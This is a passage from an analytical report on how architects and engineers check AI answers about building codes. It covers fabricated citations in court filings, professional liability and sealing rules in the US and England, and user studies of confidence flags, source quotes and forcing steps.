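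But the count probably misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that courts overlook many fabrications and do not mention all of those they notice. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts and never reach the legal databases researchers can easily search.

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 recorded so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before and have fewer fabrications to catch. Part of the decline may also disappear if he adds more cases to recent quarters. The database now lists 944 cases from before 2026, up from 712 at the end of 2025, so he seems to have added older cases long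 after the decisions.

The cases show that people failed to check, but they do not show how anyone responded to a flag. The database records the AI tool (where the court identified it), the invented material and the penalty, but not whether the user was shown a warning. A Louisiana case from May 2026, described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), comes closest to showing a response to a specific warning. A law clerk had found invented quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct the errors, and then filed the brief without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI.

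That warning was far more specific than an amber dot, and it came from a person who had found real errors. The lawyer acted on it but relied on the same tool, which does not count as verification. An architect could make the same mistake by responding to a flag by asking the tool, "Are you sure?"

Lawyers still need to check answers from specialised tools. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval-augmented generation hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Charlotin's database includes lawyers who used CoCounsel and LexisNexis products, which are made for legal work. In one case from April 2026, a court fined a lawyer $2,500 over three invented cases from a LexisNexis assistant.

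Fines and damaged reputations have therefore not been enough to get every lawyer to check. They may still have persuaded many others, whose accurate filings never appear in the database. According to the Straits Times report, Charlotin's data also suggests that time pressure contributes to the failures. Building designers are under a lot of time pressure too.

### How far this applies to building design

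Architects will probably dismiss false flags more skilfully than lay readers do, as the programmers did. The evidence gives much less reason to expect them to find errors the tool failed to flag. In the studies of experts and wrong advice, people had a suggestion in front of them to accept or reject. An architect who gets an unflagged answer among dozens of others must first decide to examine it.

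Time pressure makes professionals less likely to check a flagged answer. The programmers could each spend ten minutes on a single flawed answer, with nothing else to do, but Al Nama and colleagues describe architects, engineers and contractors as working under intense time pressure. AI may add to that pressure. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) quotes a co-chair of the American Institute of Architects' AI task force, who says that clients encourage architects to use AI in order to pay lower fees. She estimates that construction documents take about 70% of a project's time. If a client pays for fewer hours of documentation because AI speeds it up, the hours cut may include time when someone would have opened the source.

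With a link to the exact clause, an architect can check an answer more quickly than a lawyer who has to look up a case from a bare citation. But if the clause shows that an office needs a second exit, the architect also has to redraw the plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work. An architect with a finished drawing might likewise be reluctant to open a source that could mean redrawing it.

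The delay before errors surface also makes it harder to learn which flags to trust. Programmers can run their code and see within seconds whether a highlight was right. An architect may not hear about a wrong exit width until a plan reviewer catches it months later, if anyone does, and by then is unlikely to remember whether the answer was flagged. False flags are easier to learn from, because an architect who checks the source sees immediately that the answer was right. Architects may therefore learn to distrust flags faster than they learn to distrust unflagged answers.

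Scientific publishers have also been slow to respond to invented references. An audit of biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 found 2,810 that cited them. At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of those papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

Later review is the strongest reason to expect less harm in building design. Colleagues, consultants and officials may all see a drawing before anyone builds from it, and any of them could catch an error the architect missed. Review in other fields has let many errors through, though. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references, and that journals and the moderators of preprint sites catch only a fraction of such errors. The biomedical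 audit found only 4,046 invented references in papers from just over three years. The two projects searched different collections and probably differed in what they counted as invented, so both totals are uncertain.

Reviewers may use AI as well. Charlotin's database includes judges and a Québec arbitrator whose award a court annulled for relying on nonexistent authorities. A plan reviewer who asks a similar tool the same question could get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation.

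People may also check less when they know that someone else will check after them. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 40% of errors. Two reviewers who count on each other might each miss 65%, and together they would miss 42% (0.65 × 0.65). *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* draws on four decades of research on automation bias to argue that human oversight fails wherever a project specifies it "without being sized", which presumably means without working out how much checking people have time to do.

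## Who is responsible for an unchecked answer in building design

An architecture or engineering practice is usually responsible for errors in its drawings, even if an error came from an AI tool and several people reviewed the drawing afterwards. The client may still lose money because it often pays for a delay or repair first and then has to recover the cost from the practice. Contracts and local law vary, so this section describes the general pattern in the United States and England.

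### One wrong answer, from the screen to a claim

Suppose a junior designer asks a tool how many exits an office needs. The tool applies the wrong edition of the building code and returns an answer of one, when the law requires two. The answer has a low-confidence flag, but the designer has a drawing due that afternoon and draws one exit without opening the source.

The designer had the best chance of catching the error, because nobody else will see the flag. The finished drawing shows walls and a door but not where the number of exits came from. A project architect may notice from experience that an exit is missing, but has no special reason to look. The architect who signs the drawing is the last person in the practice who can stop it.

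A plan reviewer at the building authority may catch the error next, but approval does not relieve the practice of responsibility. Under the International Building Code, a permit does not authorise a violation of the code, so officials can still demand the second exit after issuing the permit. An owner can't count on compensation from the authority either. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a council that had approved a defective foundation design did not have to compensate the house's owner for the loss in value.

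| When someone finds the error | Who could find it | Who is likely to pay at first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the practice issues the drawing | Designer, project architect or signing architect | The practice, for the redrawing |
| During official review | Plan reviewer | The practice for the redesign, and the client for the delay |
| During construction | Contractor or site inspector | The client, for altering finished work |
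| After the office opens | Fire inspector, tenant or buyer | The owner, for adding an exit and for lost rent |

A client who has paid for alterations may claim the cost from the practice, and the practice's professional indemnity insurer may cover part of it. The junior designer will rarely pay, since employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. The architect who signed the drawing could also face disciplinary action from a licensing board.

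### The seal and responsible control

American architects and engineers put a personal seal on the documents they submit to building authorities. State law controls when they may do so, and many states draw on model rules from the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB). NCARB's *Rules of Conduct* allow architects to seal documents that they or people under their *responsible control* prepared. Architects may also seal some documents by other architects registered in the same jurisdiction. An AI tool is neither a supervised person nor a registered architect, so whether an architect may seal a drawing that relies on its answer presumably depends on which people made the drawing.

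The NCARB model regulations, as quoted by the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024), require the architect's seal on every sheet. The architect in the example has therefore sealed the sheet with the missing exit. NCARB's model law also makes a building permit invalid if the documents it was based on do not conform to the licensing law.

*Building an AI-ready architecture firm*, an online toolkit from the American Institute of Architects, summarises the institute's ethics rule on sealing documents. The rule defines responsible control as the degree of knowledge and supervision that the professional standard of care ordinarily requires. The *Code of Maryland Regulations* is more specific. It allows an architect to seal a document that someone else prepared, but only after approving it. To approve it, the architect must have direct knowledge and responsible control of the content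 while it is being prepared, and must also review it substantively, with authority to make revisions. Glancing over the finished sheet would not be enough. The architect probably doesn't have to open the source of every AI answer personally, but should know how the team settled something as important as the number of exits.

For engineers, the equivalent term is *responsible charge*. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes it as direct control and personal supervision, with the engineer actively engaged from conception to completion. North Carolina also requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the decisions made, according to training slides from the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026). An engineer who could say only that the tool gave the answer would have trouble meeting that requirement.

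Licensing boards have mostly applied these existing rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that its rules do not directly ban. In guidelines approved in July 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors requires a licensee who uses AI to keep responsible charge of the whole job. A more detailed 2025 position statement from NCEES, a national council of engineering boards, calls for independent checks of AI output before anyone acts on it and a clear record of methods, data sources and assumptions. The statement is not binding in itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which explained that the state had not adopted it into law or rule.

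NCARB took a similar position in 2024, holding architects accountable for everything under their seal, whatever tools they use. It also planned to review what responsible control should involve, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*.

A low-confidence flag might make AI output easier to supervise. SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024), by an engineer and a lawyer, recommends checking AI work much as one would check a colleague's, but points out that AI lacks the verbal and non-verbal cues a colleague gives. When a junior designer hesitates over the exits, the project architect will ask about them. A flag could prompt a similar question, but only if it stays attached to the answer until the reviewer sees it.

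### The standard of care

A client who sues an architect for negligence generally has to show that the architect fell below the *standard of care*, roughly the skill and care that a competent architect would have used in the same circumstances. The AIA's ethics code similarly requires the knowledge and skill ordinarily applied by architects of good standing in the same locality.

An architect who gets an answer wrong is therefore not automatically negligent. They might read the right clause carefully and still choose an interpretation that an official rejects. Even the experts in the Hong Kong fire-code study disagreed widely on about a third of the open questions. The mistake in the exit example is much harder to defend, because a competent architect knows that codes have editions and could have found the right one.

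Courts do not have to excuse a practice for leaving an AI answer unchecked, even if it argues that few architects check every answer. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for lacking working radios, which would have received storm warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. According to the AIA toolkit, AI leaves architects' duties unchanged but raises the standard for meeting them.

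The contract can set a stricter requirement. According to the toolkit, clients increasingly add clauses that limit AI-generated work, require the practice to keep records, and allow the client to audit them. If a practice promised to check AI-assisted work against the building code and did not, the client may be able to claim for breach of contract without proving that other architects would have checked.

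### Designers' duties in England

Designers in England also have legal duties, though England has no equivalent of the American seal. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022 after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. The Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023 then added rules on *dutyholders* and competence to the Building Regulations. These rules took effect in October 2023 and apply to most building work, not only to towers.

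The dutyholders are clients, designers, contractors, and the principal designer and principal contractor who coordinate the others. A designer must take all reasonable steps to ensure that work built to the design would comply with the relevant requirements. The principal designer must plan, manage and monitor the design work and take all reasonable steps to coordinate it so that the result would comply. A breach can be a criminal offence, so a designer may be prosecuted even if the client has lost nothing.

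A designer who had a link to the clause on the screen and could have opened it in a minute would struggle to argue that "all reasonable steps" did not include checking it. The duty also covers unflagged answers, because it concerns whether the design complies. This is an inference from the wording of the regulations, which do not mention AI flags.

Individuals must also have the skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours for their work, and organisations must have the capability to do it. An AI tool does not make up for missing competence. A designer who copies an answer about smoke control without ever having worked on it may be unable to tell whether the cited page supports the answer. NCEES likewise tells American engineers not to use AI to practise outside their competence.

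The developer of a new residential tower at least 18 metres or seven storeys high needs the Building Safety Regulator's approval before construction begins, and must keep a digital record of safety information known as the *golden thread*. The regulator's review is another chance to catch a wrong insulation board, but it does not remove the designer's duty.

Claims can also come many years after the work is finished. The 2022 Act extended the time limit for claims over uninhabitable homes to 15 years for work completed after the change and 30 years for homes finished before it. A practice might need to explain in 2041 why it accepted an AI answer in 2026, long after the tool has disappeared.

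### What software terms leave to the user

The tool's maker will probably be hard to hold responsible. Paul Kassabian and John Lim, the engineer and lawyer who wrote the SGH brief, predicted that technology firms would have "rock-solid" terms of use disclaiming all liability for their products' output. Under such terms, the user has to verify the answer. Kassabian and Lim were describing the industry in general and did not review particular building-code assistants, so a practice has to read its own contract.

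A disclaimer limits what the practice can recover from the vendor, but not what the client can claim from the practice, because the client never agreed to it. Suppose the missing exit costs a client $40,000 and the vendor's terms cap its liability at the $2,000 annual subscription. Even if the practice proved that the vendor was at fault, the practice or its insurer would still have to cover the remaining $38,000. Courts do not enforce every disclaimer, but the practice would also have to pay to challenge it.

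Some vendors accept part of the risk. In a report by the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA, 2025), May Winfield, a construction lawyer at the engineering firm Buro Happold, writes that some offer indemnities against copyright claims. She adds that courts have yet to test these indemnities. A copyright indemnity also does not cover a design error such as a missing exit.

A practice that builds its own tool, as Foster + Partners did, can't blame a seller for how the tool displays answers. It may rent the underlying language model, but it chooses the documents, the confidence threshold and the flag. If it lowers the threshold because staff find the flags annoying, it is also choosing to leave more errors unflagged.

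### What professional bodies tell practices to check

AIA's *Sample Firm AI Policy*, a template that firms can adapt, sets the amount of checking by what an answer is for.

| Risk tier | Examples | Required review | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal emails, meeting notes | A quick check that the result is reasonable | The user |
| Medium | Code summaries, draft specification text | Comparison with trusted sources, and a note in the project record if the use is significant | Project architect or project manager |
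| High | Final code interpretation, life-safety analysis, content behind sealed documents | Qualified people produce or fully re-verify the final work, and record the use and review | Architect of record, who takes professional responsibility for the project |

These tiers don't depend on the tool's confidence. The exit answer is high-risk with or without a flag, so a flag could add a check or change the order of checks, but it could not make a check unnecessary. The same answer might also start in a lower tier, as part of a code summary that a project manager can approve, and become high-risk once someone draws the door. The practice needs a way to notice that change, because by then the designer may be working from the summary instead of the tool.

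The policy also warns that AI routinely cites superseded codes, and tells staff to check every code citation against the edition currently adopted in the jurisdiction. This check would probably have caught the wrong edition in the example. It needs a small adjustment for projects already under way, because an older edition may still govern a project permitted before the code changed.

Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. The AIA toolkit therefore advises firms to add the time spent generating an answer to the time spent verifying it, and to treat AI as saving time only if the total is less than the traditional method would take.

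The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone further than the AIA by making its requirements mandatory. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has applied to its members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026, but it does not bind architects who are not members. It covers AI outputs that materially affect a surveying service, such as a summary that a surveyor relies on in a report.

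The surveyor must record a decision about the reliability of such an output. The record must list any assumptions and main concerns, the reason for each concern, and whether anything could lessen it. It must end with a statement of whether the firm can reasonably use the output for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for using the output. The standard does not mention low-confidence flags, but a flag would fit among the concerns, and opening the source would be an obvious way to lessen that concern.

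Firms that produce outputs in high volume must examine random samples at regular intervals, but do not need a written decision for each output. They remain accountable for every output. Like the samples of unflagged answers described earlier, these samples can reveal missed errors but leave most of them uncorrected.

RICS takes the standard into account in disciplinary cases and expects that judges probably will too. *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, points to consequences for professional indemnity insurers and brokers. A surveyor who relied on a flagged output without recording a decision in writing would have broken a mandatory rule, which could make a negligence claim harder to defend.

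RIBA has moved more slowly. During 2026 it planned to develop a policy on responsible AI use and an AI supplement to its Plan of Work, Britain's standard description of project stages. Croft and Benz (2026) describe these plans in *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary of RIBA's latest survey.

### How many practices use AI and have rules for it

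In RIBA's surveys, the share of practices using AI at least occasionally rose from 41% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 and 74% in 2026. RIBA's announcement, reproduced in CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), describes the last two figures as the share of practices using AI "for most projects". That appears to be a mistake, because only 14% of practices in the 2025 survey used it on most or all projects.

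Croft and Benz report that 40% of AI users in the 2026 survey used AI to check compliance with standards and regulations. If that share applies to practices, about 30% of all practices surveyed did so (0.74 × 0.40). Only 19% of practices had a written AI policy, up from 15% a year earlier, although 56% of those with 50 or more staff had one. Some practices are therefore probably using AI on regulatory questions without written rules about who checks the answers.

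Large, famous studios are further ahead. Of the 26 that answered Dezeen, 25 were using AI and 19 confirmed they had a policy, but another 27 declined to comment or did not reply.

None of these figures measures how often architects check an answer. A policy may require a check that nobody has time for, and a small practice without a policy may check everything. In the 2025 survey, 50% of practices using AI disagreed that it had made their specifications more accurate and 16% agreed, which hints that users have doubts. Such doubts are a reason to check, but the experiments on checking found that doubt often doesn't lead to a check.

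### What a recorded flag could prove

A tool's log might record that a flag appeared beside the exit answer at 2.14 pm and that nobody opened the source. Lawyers could argue over how much this would matter in a dispute. The reasoning below is based on the general duties already described, not on a court decision or an insurer's statement about flags.

The client's lawyer could use the log to argue that the practice had a specific warning and ignored an easy precaution. American courts sometimes compare costs much as a practice does when it uses them to set a threshold. Under an approach Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a person may be negligent for skipping a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would avoid.

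Suppose a ten-minute check costs the practice $25 and a missing exit costs $40,000. In the 1,000-answer example, 40% of flagged answers are wrong, so the expected loss from skipping a check is $16,000, assuming the check would find the error and nobody else would. With these figures, it would be a poor defence for the practice to argue that most flagged answers are correct and that its staff had learned to dismiss the flags.

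A flag makes the failure to check look worse, but the same calculation suggests that a missing flag is unlikely to excuse the practice. An unflagged answer has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is about $1,880, or 75 times the cost of the check. Even if later reviewers would catch nine errors in ten, the expected loss would be about $188, still more than the check costs.

A practice could try to show that its flag was reliable enough to justify trusting unflagged answers. It would need test results on similar questions with the same model and threshold, and those results might instead show that the practice knew how many errors the flag missed. Better models do not remove the problem. Dan Reynolds of the engineering firm Walter P Moore told the ASCE that even if AI were right 98% of the time, the remaining 2% would be much harder to identify and correct.

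The log is also limited as evidence against the practice. It proves that the flag was on the screen, but not that the designer noticed or understood it. If the flag was a small amber dot that nobody had explained, the practice's training and choice of software may look worse than the designer's conduct. The designer may also have checked the answer with a colleague or in a printed code, which the software wouldn't record.

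A record can help the practice if someone did check the flagged answer. A note that an architect opened the clause, confirmed the edition and gave a reason for accepting the answer is evidence of reasonable care, even if the answer later proves wrong. The AIA's sample log has columns for the date, project, purpose, tool, risk tier and reviewer. A practice that wants this protection would have to add columns for the flag, the source and edition consulted, and the reviewer's conclusion.

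A practice that switched off flags or logging to keep ignored warnings out of court would still have the duty to check, and it would lose the evidence of the checks it did make. Deleting records after an error is even riskier, because courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence. Under the AIA's sample policy, firms must preserve prompts, outputs and related files whenever AI may have contributed to an error or complaint.

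Insurance is the least settled part of the argument. Winfield compares blaming an AI tool to blaming a calculator for a mathematical error, and thinks this is unlikely to be a legitimate defence. But she is unsure whether insurance would cover the resulting claim. Professional indemnity policies cover negligence, and relying on output that an architect knows could be wrong might not count as negligence, leaving the architect to pay personally. RIBA published her article as an outside contribution, not as its own position. Architects in RIBA's 2026 research also worried about whether their policies would cover AI-related errors.

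On Winfield's more worrying reading, a flag could both help prove the claim against the practice and give the insurer a reason not to pay it. A good argument against that reading is that everyone who uses these tools knows their answers could be wrong, so if that knowledge were enough to remove cover, almost no reliance on AI would be covered. Overlooking a flag before a deadline is ordinary carelessness, which the insurance is meant to cover. An architect who reads the warning, understands that the office may lack a required exit and issues the drawing anyway is in a weaker position. Before introducing the tool, the practice can ask its insurer how the policy treats both cases.

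## Designs meant to get answers checked

An architecture practice that is responsible for unchecked errors can set stricter rules for its staff. It can also change the tool so that checking takes less time, starts from the right detail or can't be skipped. Researchers have tested several such designs, though none of the experiments below involved building codes or architects.

### Quoting the source beside the claim

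A tool can print the sentence it relied on next to each claim, so users don't have to search a PDF. People whom Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested this. Saving effort seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task without it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, compared two versions of an AI assistant with 26 creative professionals, who used it to develop climate stories from 162 documents. Each person spent 20 minutes with each version. Both versions showed quotes with numbered badges that opened the source. One also underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely its words matched the document, and clicking the quote opened the document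 at the quoted passage.

| Average per person | Plain quotes | Coloured, clickable quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Source documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Openings shorter than 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 |
| Trust in the assistant (out of 7) | 4.6 | 5.1 |

The sixfold rise in hovers came from the coloured underlines, which the plain version didn't have and which accounted for 525 of the 555 hovers. The other 30 were on the badges, about 1.2 per person, which is fewer than in the plain version. The increase in documents opened could be due to chance, but the increase in brief openings was statistically significant. The colours did direct attention, since people hovered over low-confidence quotes about 3.2 times each and over high-confidence ones 0.9 times.

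The yellow and red underlines were also accurate. They marked 84 of 1,340 quotes. The researchers reviewed those 84 and found 79 wrong, mostly invented or attributed to the wrong source. They did not review the green quotes, so the number of missed errors is unknown. The task was easy, because the software only compared the words of a quote with the words of a document. It would give a green underline to an occupant-load factor copied exactly from the wrong edition of a building code, and the rise in trust would then do harm. *VArify* (2026) reports that even experts in knowledge graphs (maps of how facts connect) could trust wrong answers too much when a helpful-looking diagram came with them.

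*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measured whether people found more errors, something Xu and colleagues did not measure. In the experiment, 162 online participants judged whether AI answers about articles were right. One group had each article as a PDF, another had the top-ranked passages, and the third had help from a language model. The groups judged 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% of the answers correctly, and the differences were not significant. The researchers excluded cases in which people seemed not to have used the material, so these figures describe how accurately people judge answers when they do check. Short passages may save time, but this experiment gives no sign that they make checks more reliable than the full document does.

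Quotes also take up space, and one storyteller called them "a big wall of text". Xu and colleagues suggest colouring only the badges and showing a quote when the user hovers. This fits the behaviour reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, where hovers outnumbered clicks. For answers about building codes, lost context is a more serious problem, because a quote giving a factor of 150 sq ft per person can leave out the exception two lines below it.

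### Naming what is doubtful

An amber dot beside the answer "one exit" doesn't show an architect whether the floor area, the edition of the building code or the sprinklers are in doubt. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more specific tool, which marks small parts of a long answer, such as a date or a conflict between two sentences, and ranks them by how likely they are to need checking. Clicking a mark opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it.

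The researchers compared U-Lens with a version that used the same scoring method but labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, reviewed one AI-written text with each version before passing it to an imaginary teammate. They could make only five checks per text.

Participants finished in 22.3 minutes on average with U-Lens, compared with 28.8 with the labels. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on text that contained no error with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 with the labels. After checking, they judged 72.5% of the items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not significant. The averages for checks and correct judgments are impossible for 18 people making five checks each but possible for 16, so the analysis may have left two people out. U-Lens therefore helped people decide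 where to look, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them judge what they found.

The experiment tested the design as a whole, so the ranking may have mattered more than the explanations. Its figures also understate waste, because the researchers used a small model and chose texts with a fair number of errors. In the 1,000-answer example, most flags are on right answers, and adding explanations to the cards would not change that.

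The main drawback was reduced attention to unmarked text. Six participants worried that they had read in fragments or overlooked unmarked text, and one said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". With building codes, the card may also give the wrong reason for doubt. If it flags the occupant-load factor, the architect may open the 2018 table, find 150 there and feel reassured. A card that read "edition not confirmed for this project" would direct the architect to the city's code instead.

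### Asking instead of guessing

When a question leaves out the storey or the edition, the tool could ask for it. This should prevent some errors, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that asking also changes how people treat the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, with a short list of requirements. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one answer that met the requirements and two that each broke one of them.

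| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People were more likely to miss an error when it concerned a point the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the answers with such errors, compared with 43% of those whose error lay elsewhere. In the smart-lock task, for instance, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock personally. It then recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the requirements set a one-week deadline. People may have felt that the matter was settled once the assistant had asked about it, or they may have looked less carefully at an answer that matched their own choice. The experiment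 can't distinguish between these explanations.

A tool for architects could have the same problem. When prompted to say whether the office is a call centre, the designer might answer no, and the tool might then use an outdated factor for ordinary offices.

The experiment shows only the drawback of questions, because the researchers planted the same number of errors in both groups and asked about preferences, which did not affect the requirements. A question about the edition could remove an error. If acceptance rates changed in an office as they did here, questions would have to remove more than a quarter of the wrong answers for users to accept fewer wrong answers overall (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75). Asking about the edition, storey and sprinklers might well do that, though nobody has measured it. Zheng and colleagues suggest prompting the user after the answer to compare it with the requirements,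 and having the software recheck the points it asked about.

### Declining to answer

At the original threshold in the 1,000-answer example, a tool that abstained instead of flagging would withhold 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones. The architect couldn't accept any of the 60 wrong answers, but would have to look up all 150 from scratch. If each lookup takes 30 minutes and each check takes ten, the lookups would take 75 hours, compared with 25 hours for checking every flagged answer.

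Xu and colleagues provide slight evidence of how users react to refusals. They told their assistant to refuse questions that its documents didn't cover. Some participants received the reply "not enough information", and one called such replies "hard stops" and expected a partial answer instead. Designers with a deadline might turn to a general chatbot that never refuses, which would leave them worse off than if they had received a flagged answer.

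They might also reword the question until the tool answers. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a survey of staff who used a human-resources assistant, found that rephrasing was the most common reaction to a poor answer, while fewer people turned to a colleague or another channel. A tool could make this less tempting by withholding only the part it can't support. For example, it might explain how to calculate the number of exits, list the floor area and storey it used, and leave the occupant-load factor blank because it doesn't have the Houston code.

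### Required steps

*Cognitive forcing functions* make users do something before they can accept an answer. The idea came from medicine and aviation, which used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such steps reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the most effective ones. Later results have been less consistent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing steps made automation bias worse.

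In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written drafts along with the plan behind each draft. Three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify assumptions in the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

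The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. It did significantly better than the what-if group, but not significantly better than the group with no questions. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of a correct judgment compared with no questions. That analysis also reversed the simple finding that people did worse on drafts with errors, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong backwards. If they did, the second analysis supports the questions about assumptions. Until they clear this up, the study is weak evidence either way. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another case of people preferring a design that did not help them most.

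None of this research tests the obvious rule for a code assistant, that users must open the source before they can copy an answer. A designer in a hurry could satisfy that rule with one click. Asking the designer to type the edition and the factor from the cited page would be harder to fake and would focus the effort on the likely mistake. A general pause lacks that focus, and *VArify* observes that forcing steps encourage reflection without showing where the fault is. Typing two values might take a minute once the page is open, but having to do it for every answer would soon annoy people.

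### Highlights compared with a plain disclaimer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024; published at the CHI 2025 conference) compared three ways of making people more careful in an experiment with 400 online participants. They answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After giving each first answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The second saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it, the third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and the fourth saw reasoning that implied the answer without stating it.

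The table covers the logic questions, and only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which is a forcing step, yet people given plain advice still switched to more than half of the wrong answers. Highlighting significantly reduced switching to wrong answers. It also seemed to make people less likely to follow right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice.

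The balance matters more for a tool that is usually right. Suppose 1,000 answers contradict what architects first thought, and 900 of them are right. At the rates in the table, architects would accept 18 fewer wrong answers and 126 fewer right ones with highlighting. With the disclaimer, they would accept 12 fewer wrong answers and 45 more right ones.

The disclaimer's success is surprising, because it appears on every answer and can't show which ones are wrong. The effect may not last, since each participant saw the disclaimer at most four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore such messages. On the bean jars, neither the disclaimer nor anything else clearly improved the balance. Participants also couldn't consult a source, so the disclaimer could only have made them reconsider an answer, not check it. The highlights marked words to which the model had given low probabilities,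 which are a poor guide to errors, so highlights based on a better score might have worked better.

People also spent longer on highlighted advice than on plain advice, and rated it less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had chosen wrongly whether to follow the advice than when they had chosen correctly. People took longest when the advice only implied the answer. On the bean jars, implying the answer also cut the share of people who moved their estimates at all towards useful advice from 91% to 67%, perhaps because they had to do the final sum themselves.

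### Second reviewers and random samples

A practice can also send flagged answers to a named colleague who knows the codes. No published test of this arrangement for AI answers appears to exist. The nearest description is in *Verified, not generated* (2026), which concerns university study materials that a model writes from a course's own documents and a named expert checks before students see them. Limiting the model to those documents makes checking manageable because the expert only has to compare the text with them, although checking "relocates work rather than removing it".

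Checking the 1,000 answers would take 25 hours of a reviewer's time, which is expensive. The practice could have designers record a conclusion before they pass an answer on, so that they don't leave all the checking to the reviewer. The reviewer could work out the rule before looking at the tool's answer, which should make a plausible wrong figure less likely to confirm a mistaken memory.

Routing doesn't catch errors in unflagged answers, so the reviewer also needs to check random samples of those. Checking 100 would take about 17 hours, but smaller samples can be misleading. A sample of 50 has a little under a 10% chance of containing no errors, and the practice might then conclude that its unflagged answers are safe.

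### A procedure for one code question

The procedure below combines these measures for the 6,000 sq ft office in Houston in 2022. A tool that had only the 2018 International Building Code would recommend one exit for this office, but the law required two.

| Step | What happens with the exit question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the project's facts | The project architect confirms the city, permit date, governing edition, storey, use and sprinklers from official documents | Proposal |
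| 2. Ask for missing facts | The sprinkler entry is blank, so the tool asks for it before answering | Tested only for preferences, where people then accepted more wrong answers |
| 3. Compare editions | The software finds that its passage is from the 2018 code and Houston uses an older factor, so it withholds the number of exits | Proposal; some users disliked complete refusals |
| 4. Name the doubt and quote the clause | The screen shows the 2018 table entry, with the note "edition does not match project" | Partly tested: more efficient checks with U-Lens, more attention to doubtful quotes in the study by Xu and colleagues |
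| 5. Require two entries | The designer opens Houston's code and types its edition and factor, which is 100 | Proposal; tests of other required steps gave mixed results |
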